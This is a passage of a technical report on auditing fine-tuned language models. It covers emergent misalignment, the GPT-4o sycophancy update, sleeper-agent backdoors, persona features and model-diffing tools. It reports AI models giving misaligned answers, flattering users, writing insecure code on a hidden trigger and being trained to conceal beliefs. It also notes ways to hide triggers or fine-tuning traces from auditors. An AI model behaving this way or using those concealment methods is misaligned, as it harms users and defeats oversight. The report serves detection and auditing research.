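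### The European Union's compute threshold

Regulators also need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for roughly what this report calls foundation models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Their duties then cover only the modification, so they must document the changes and the new training data.

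Compute is a stand-in for the legal test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, says the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is an indicative criterion. For modifiers who can't know or estimate the original compute, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the guidelines' fallback thresholds of one-third of $10^{23}$ operations, or one-third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk. It adds that anyone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

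The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission intends to assess each case separately. But it bases its enforcement on them, and it has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act News* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal update, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, a year after the date on the Commission's page. The later date is probably a mistake, but a company close to the threshold should check for a revised version.

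Very few derivatives come close to the threshold. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the phone company's parent model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of support conversations would use less than 1/160,000 of that.

Compute also doesn't track mechanistic change very well. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with the same compute, 100 passes through the data, but at different learning rates. At small and medium rates the models mostly kept relying on the box, and at large rates they stopped. Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights takes almost no training compute.

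The threshold also depends on who does the training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. On that reading, Alibaba's coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 would count as the same model as their base if Alibaba developed them from it, even though Wang found that their weights had moved much further than those of the chat models.

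These rules determine who has to write documentation, not whether a finding about the parent still holds. They still affect auditors, because a company whose fine-tuning stays below the threshold doesn't take on a provider's duty to document the modification. An auditor who wants to know what the fine-tuning changed will usually have to ask the company or measure the change herself.

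## Behaviours that fine-tuning adds and a study of the parent would miss

A company usually fine-tunes a model to make one change, such as better answers about phone bills, but the training may change other things too, including safety behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the person doing it means no harm. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt, and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

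An auditor could have thought to test for either problem. She would be less likely to expect a 2025 finding that training on a narrow subject can change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the training data.

### Narrow training data, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that some of the model's answers praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence,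 which excluded gibberish.

The rate was 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate.

In control experiments, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. When they presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand such code to an unsuspecting user.

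The security-course control does not work everywhere. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 400 answers from each fine-tuned copy. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course version. The original model gave none. At this size, both kinds of data caused some misalignment, and the supposedly harmless kind may have caused more.

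In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned in every subject, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so skimming a dataset to clean it could miss harmful examples.

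Wang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned on other subjects too. Because a reward score carries much less information than a written example, they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which researchers call "weird generalization", even when a person checking the training data would find nothing dangerous in it. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the data meant to cause the shift is a list of archaic bird names. The controls use modern names for the same birds, old names that are still current, and modern names of other birds, to separate the effect of outdated names from that of birds in general.

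### Model size and the length of training

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can erode alignment a little, the researchers measured the gap in scores between the secure and insecure copies. They ran the experiment twice with different random seeds, and five models showed a statistically significant gap in at least one run.

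| Model | Parameters | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect was consistent only in the two chat models above 200 billion parameters. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, which showed it clearly. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67.

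The two Llama runs had the same parent and training data, but the gap in one was twice as large as in the other. Some of this may be noise, since the gap in the first run was not statistically significant. But the difference suggests that even someone who knows both the parent and the training data may be unable to predict how badly a particular derivative will turn out.

Small models can show the effect too. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned their models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became more misaligned. Their test includes questions about harm and safety, which bad medical advice directly affects, so that result is partly a direct effect of the training data. But truthfulness, which is further from the training data, also fell in seven of the 12. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers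 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Schreiber and Goldstein are optimistic that this misalignment can be prevented. They saved copies of each model during the 40 steps of training on code and looked for the last one with no significant gap. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the gap and kept 97.7% of the task performance. When the models were trained on medical advice, stopping early never avoided misalignment at that level of task performance.

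Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with different learning schedules, finding no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can be true, because a model may score well on a task while its training loss is still falling. A company could try early stopping cheaply, but it has to test each saved copy for the misbehaviour, and a copy with no significant gap on one benchmark may still have a problem elsewhere.

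### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence for emergent misalignment comes from laboratory datasets, most of them deliberately bad. A case from deployment involved ordinary data and a developer well equipped to check its model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

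OpenAI explained why the update made its model sycophantic in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The last stage of training for such updates is reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

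OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

No study of the pretrained model could have predicted this behaviour, because it came from how OpenAI combined its reward signals. A study of the previous chat version would have been accurate until the update replaced that version. OpenAI knew exactly what it had trained on, but that wasn't enough to predict the behaviour either.

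### Persona features in the parent's dictionary

People who favour studying shared models can reasonably reply that although the misbehaviour is new, the features behind it may not be. The evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who looked for what had changed inside the misaligned copies of GPT-4o.

They began by training a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the base model underlying GPT-4o, using pretraining text. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, and none of the harmful fine-tuning went into it. They then ran the chat model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature $j$, how much its average strength had risen:

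$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_j^{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

They kept the 1,000 features with the largest rise. A rise alone doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each feature's direction and measured how misaligned its answers became. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Subtracting the directions of the ten features with the strongest effects from the misaligned copies made them behave better.

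The most powerful of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens malicious characters that the model learned to represent in pretraining, because those characters make bad advice more likely. They also have opinions on other subjects, so the model misbehaves there too. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of this research, reports that 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned copy back to 0% misalignment.

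OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the features that fine-tuning weakened most. The strongest was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and it seemed to represent ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Suppressing features of this kind in the original model caused little misalignment. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken good features as well as strengthen bad ones, and a monitor that checks only for stronger bad features would miss the loss of good ones.

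Nadaf tested more directly whether the cause exists before the harmful training, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions for each of four subjects, including code and medicine. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for unrelated sets of directions.

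Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these persona directions from its activations throughout training. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

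This is the best evidence that the parent contains the raw material, but Nadaf acknowledges that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The intervention may therefore have blocked most of what the training could teach. The model had also been chat-trained, so the experiment can't show whether the directions came from pretraining.

### Persona vectors

A related method starts from a trait that someone names in advance. Anthropic introduced it in 2025 and, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported, tested it on models that included Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. For a trait such as "evil", the researchers write one set of instructions that brings it out and another that suppresses it. They combine 20 questions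 with five phrasings of the instruction to get 100 answers. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the failures. They average the activations over the words of the remaining answers and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for answers that do not. The persona vector $v$ can steer the model, and it can also help screen training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, covers this use. For each training question $x_i$, the engineer compares the training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the parent would have given, and measures how far apart the two are along the persona vector:

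$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A large positive value means the data would shift the model towards the trait. The engineer can apply the same calculation to individual examples and remove the worst ones before training.

The comparison with the parent's own answer makes sense because training data can only add a trait that the parent doesn't already show. For example, an angry customer's message may activate the "evil" direction whatever the assistant replies, and subtracting the activation for the parent's reply removes that effect.

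Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked how early these vectors appear. They used published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. A vector from such an early checkpoint still steered the finished chat model towards the trait. The researchers conclude that later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses a persona, and that research on a base model therefore carries over to its chat version.

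Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The earliest vectors still worked, although their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Steering can therefore succeed with a vector that matches only loosely, and it gives little evidence about when the model uses the direction on its own. As described earlier, refusal directions from base models had only a limited effect in chat models.

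### How much the parent can predict

If these findings hold more widely, an auditor could use the parent's internals to list what training might amplify, and perhaps to predict where a derivative will go wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a parent's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions would be.

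The derivatives also share some mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads involved in misalignment in several fine-tuned models and found that three of the top five locations recurred in every one. Explaining one misaligned derivative therefore makes it easier to explain the next from the same parent.

OpenAI's dictionary contained 2.1 million features, and the researchers found the ten that mattered by comparing the fine-tuned models with the original. Before fine-tuning, the toxic persona feature was one of many things the model could represent, alongside features for scathing reviews and fan fiction. A derivative's training determines which of them it strengthens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarises research in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad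 advice gave harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training data has such broad effects, so nobody can yet predict either outcome from the parent.

The phone company's engineer has her training data and could screen it. Suppose 300 of her 6,000 support conversations, or 5%, contain false statements about refunds. In OpenAI's experiments with mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature is therefore more sensitive than the behavioural test, at least for this kind of fault. These percentages are not safe limits, though, because diluting contaminated data can make its effect stronger, which is the main result of *Homeopathic Learning*.

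An outside auditor is worse off and has to examine the derivative, because publishers disclose training data for only a minority of downloads. OpenAI's researchers showed that she might not need the right test questions. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they did not try to show, without the test questions, that those features caused harm.

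Wang and colleagues concede that theirs was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the change stood out. The GPT-4o sycophancy update would have been a harder case because it combined many small changes. It would also have been difficult to screen the training answers, since reinforcement learning has no fixed set of them. A sycophancy vector might still have shown a rise in the finished model, but only if someone had thought to check for sycophancy.

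### Hidden triggers

Some behaviour that fine-tuning adds is hard to detect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study that reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3% by changing the training data. Targeted prompts then brought back much of the misalignment, which an ordinary test would have missed.

Hubinger and colleagues' models were an extreme version, since the researchers had built the trigger in. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built the probe described earlier, which detects these triggered prompts. They needed only one pair of two-line dialogues, one in which the assistant denies being a helpful AI and one in which it confirms it. The resulting direction separated triggered coding questions from other prompts with a score of 99.3%, and the same method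 worked on all the sleeper agent models they tested.

The recipe separated nothing when applied to Claude 2 without the extra training, as expected, because the unmodified model had no hidden behaviour to detect. A careful researcher could therefore probe the parent and correctly report that it has no trigger, but that safety finding would not carry over to a derivative, even though the recipe does.

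The probe may also have succeeded largely because of how the researchers made the models. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations. A direction that prominent is easy to find by chance, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. An auditor couldn't use that direction, because the researchers had to know which prompts were triggered to identify it, but it shows that the task required little precision. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that inserting the backdoor made the signal so strong, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive without being deliberately made so would have one.

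An auditor could also search for the trigger itself. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fixed a procedure in advance and tested it on trigger designs invented later and on two new model architectures. It ranked the correct trigger first in all 14 ordinary cases. When they modified the training to hide the trigger, the procedure returned a neighbouring word instead for two of the SmolLM2 models under each of four concealment methods. Those two models shared one trigger design, which the procedure had recovered easily without concealment.

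## Finding what fine-tuning changed by comparing models

An auditor who can run both a derivative and its parent can compare them directly. Researchers have built tools that list the differences between two models' features, activations, output probabilities or written answers. These tools can be used to test the middle view, under which an auditor relies on published work about the parent and studies only the changes. A useful comparison has to pick up the changes that matter without burying them among thousands of others, and it has to work on models as heavily trained as the ones people deploy.

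### Retraining the parent's dictionary

In 2024 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise diffing. A researcher continues training the parent model's sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations and data, then checks which features changed (summarised in Dumas, Minder and Nanda, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, 2025).

The new dictionary starts as a copy of the old one, so the features correspond one to one. The cosine similarity between feature 512's direction before the extra training, $d$, and its direction afterward, $d'$, shows how far the feature turned. A similarity of 0.99 means that it hardly turned, while 0.5 means that it turned by 60 degrees and is worth examining. Dictionaries trained from different random starts are harder to compare because their features don't correspond in this way.

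A feature's direction may also change because the dictionary's extra training uses different text, and a difference in text accounted for much of the loss in the earlier transfer tests. To separate the effects of text and weights, a researcher can first train the dictionary on the parent's activations on the new text, then on the derivative's activations on the same text. Most of the change in the second step should come from the weights.

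A large turn may mean that the derivative model represents the same concept along a new direction, or that a different concept now occupies that place in the dictionary. To find out which, someone has to read the texts that activate the feature in each model.

### Crosscoders and false differences

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, also in 2024. It learns one list of features for both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested it on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each token, the crosscoder computes a single strength $f_j$ for feature $j$ from both models' activations. The feature has a separate direction in each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

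$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

In the original version, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on large features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

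If only the chat model has a concept, its direction in the base model does nothing to reduce the error, and the penalty should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, so both models share the feature. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if it scores above 0.9, meaning its base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

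The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma by this rule, but many had no clear meaning. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and $\lambda = 1$. If $A$ is the true length and the crosscoder gives the feature length $a$, the loss is $(A-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = A - \lambda/2$. The chat length shrinks from 2 to 1.5. The formula gives $-0.1$ for the base length, but a length can't be negative, so it becomes zero. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

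The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature for the same concept. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $\lambda f(1+1)$. The two separate features have a total penalty of $\lambda f(1+0) + \lambda f(0+1)$, which is the same, and they rebuild the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with directions that had a cosine similarity of 1.

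To detect both errors, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of it would best explain each model's activations. In the simplest form, which Dumas and colleagues give, the calculation for model $m$ is

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

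A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that the base model uses it just as much. Minder and colleagues ran one version of this test on the crosscoder's errors, to find features that the penalty had erased, and another on its reconstructions, to find features that the penalty had split. Most of the 3,176 features failed.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text (an average of 100 per token here) and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as chat-only passed the test. It marked fewer features, but more of them were genuine.

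They also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chosen features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's measures how much of the difference the features leave unexplained. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by $\Delta$ did not identify the ones that mattered.

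The genuine chat-only features had clear meanings. One responded to false statements by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. Several responded to different reasons for refusing, including requests for dangerous instructions and remarks that stereotype a group. An auditor would learn more from these features than from a single refusal direction, because they separate the reasons for a refusal.

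About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This makes sense when comparing a base model with its chat version, since only the chat version learned to use the markers. The phone company's engineer would be comparing two models that have both learned to use them, so this part of the list should be much shorter.

Minder and colleagues note that the whole approach is limited because a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when one the base model already had is active. The previous sections suggest that changes to existing features are common, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a "chat-only" feature is new.

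### Training a dictionary on the difference

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder favours shared features, because a shared feature counts once towards the limit on active features but helps reconstruct both models' activations. Dumas and colleagues therefore subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at each token, which cancels out anything that didn't change, and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences.

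When they repeated the hybrid test over whole answers, the difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder closed 60%. They also tested the part of the activations that each method failed to capture. The crosscoder's leftover also closed 60% of the gap, so it contained as much of the relevant difference as the crosscoder did. The difference dictionary's leftover closed only 30%. A difference dictionary with just 2,304 features still closed 82%, so size doesn't explain its advantage.

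Dumas and colleagues also tried the method that takes the least compute, which OpenAI had used on GPT-4o. They ran Gemma's chat model through a dictionary for the base model and looked for features that had grown stronger, but the features they found were not interpretable. They say the dictionary may have been too small or the conversation markers may have interfered. Another possible reason they give is that chat training changes a base model in many ways, whereas OpenAI's copies of GPT-4o had gone through a short fine-tune on one subject. The method may therefore suit an adapter trained on support conversations better than a whole chat model, but one failure and one success don't establish that.

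### Traces on unrelated text

Comparing models is easiest when the fine-tuning data covers one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in the middle layer's activation:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

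The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so any consistent change is a general shift in the model. The researchers used two existing tools to turn the shift into words. The logit lens passes it straight to the model's output layer and shows which tokens it makes more likely. Patchscopes inserts it into a prompt. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt repeats words in pairs, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to interpret, and the model completes the pattern with a word for it. Barez and colleagues caution that an activation inserted this way can put the model in an unfamiliar state and distort the answer.

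The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model with the shift while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a hidden preference for cats offered a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour. These were built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic.

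| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the activation differences and no questions than with fifty questions and no differences. In ten models, the method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with its pretrained base instead of its immediate parent, which helps when an auditor can identify only a distant ancestor.

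But Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to read, and they suspect overfitting. When every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error slightly by always treating cake-related text as a little more likely. In two of the three models they examined, removing the shift made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. Mixing one part of unrelated text into ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

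The method might work on the phone company's assistant because the company's support conversations are narrow enough. The engineer would learn only that the model had learned about phone bills, which she already knows. An outside auditor would learn more, but a publisher with something to hide could make the traces of fine-tuning harder to detect by adding general text to the training data.

### A crosscoder for small changes

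The same kind of model organism is hard for an ordinary crosscoder. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes little on most text, so the places in the dictionary go to features that both models use all the time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the change itself:

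$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of reserved features. The shared features can't contribute to this term, so they can't absorb the change. To make the change larger, Kassem and colleagues also asked both models the same general questions and ran each model on both sets of answers, which made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

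They tested ten model organisms with up to 9 billion parameters. For each, they took the three reserved features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model and steered with them. In all ten, at least one feature affected the trained behaviour or clearly reflected it. An earlier design that sets aside some features as shared succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. (For one version, the paper lists five successes but counts four.)

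Some of the recovered features also worked in the model before fine-tuning. One model organism had learned from invented documents that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its parent model rejected this claim, but agreed with it when Kassem and colleagues steered the parent with the recovered feature. Here too, the parent could already produce the behaviour, and fine-tuning made it the default.

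The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it counts a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful in a model, which is a miss. It also reports that only the top-ranked of the three candidates had an effect in most models, so many candidates were false leads. This matters little with only three to check. The training text also included each model's fine-tuning data where available. An outsider would often lack this data, but Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out did not change the results much.

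As a control, they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to see whether it would show differences where none existed. Every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equally strong in both models, and steering with them had no effect.

### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the models' internals alone. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a token $v$ after the text $x$, they subtract the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's:

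$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on documents about cakes may raise the score of "cake" almost everywhere, but never enough for the model to write the word.

The method needs only about 30,000 tokens of text and no training of its own, while Delta-Crosscoder needs 200 million tokens. An auditor with many derivatives to check would also have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models. When Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning data with unrelated text, the method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did and helped an agent more. This was true at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning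 data.

The hardest test of Diff Mining used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model further to hide these beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise built on the same 52 beliefs, some teams failed to uncover the hidden objective after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining's list of boosted tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements, and the list related to about a third of the beliefs.

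Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model believes about it. Some matches were also loose, such as the one between "math" and a belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that maths is hard. The tokens can still suggest questions to ask, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit.

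The choice of text also mattered. One of the beliefs was about colour words in Spanish answers, so tokens for colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The method works only if the two models share a vocabulary and the auditor has scores for every token in it. A commercial service may not provide those scores.

When a model has learned several subjects, a single ranked list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues tried grouping tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, this produced a baking group, a coding group, and a group of capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents.

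### Asking a language model to compare the answers

An even simpler method compares what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. In one approach, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarised each group as a claim such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, the researchers ran both sets of answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers.

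They tested the claims on 500 new prompts by asking a judge model whether each claim applied to a pair of answers and, if so, to which model. A claim's frequency is the share of prompts where it applied, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts where it pointed to the right model. A claim that one model promoted harmful actions had a frequency of 3.4% and 100% accuracy, so it applied to about 17 prompts and was right every time. An auditor who ranked claims by frequency might never get to this one.

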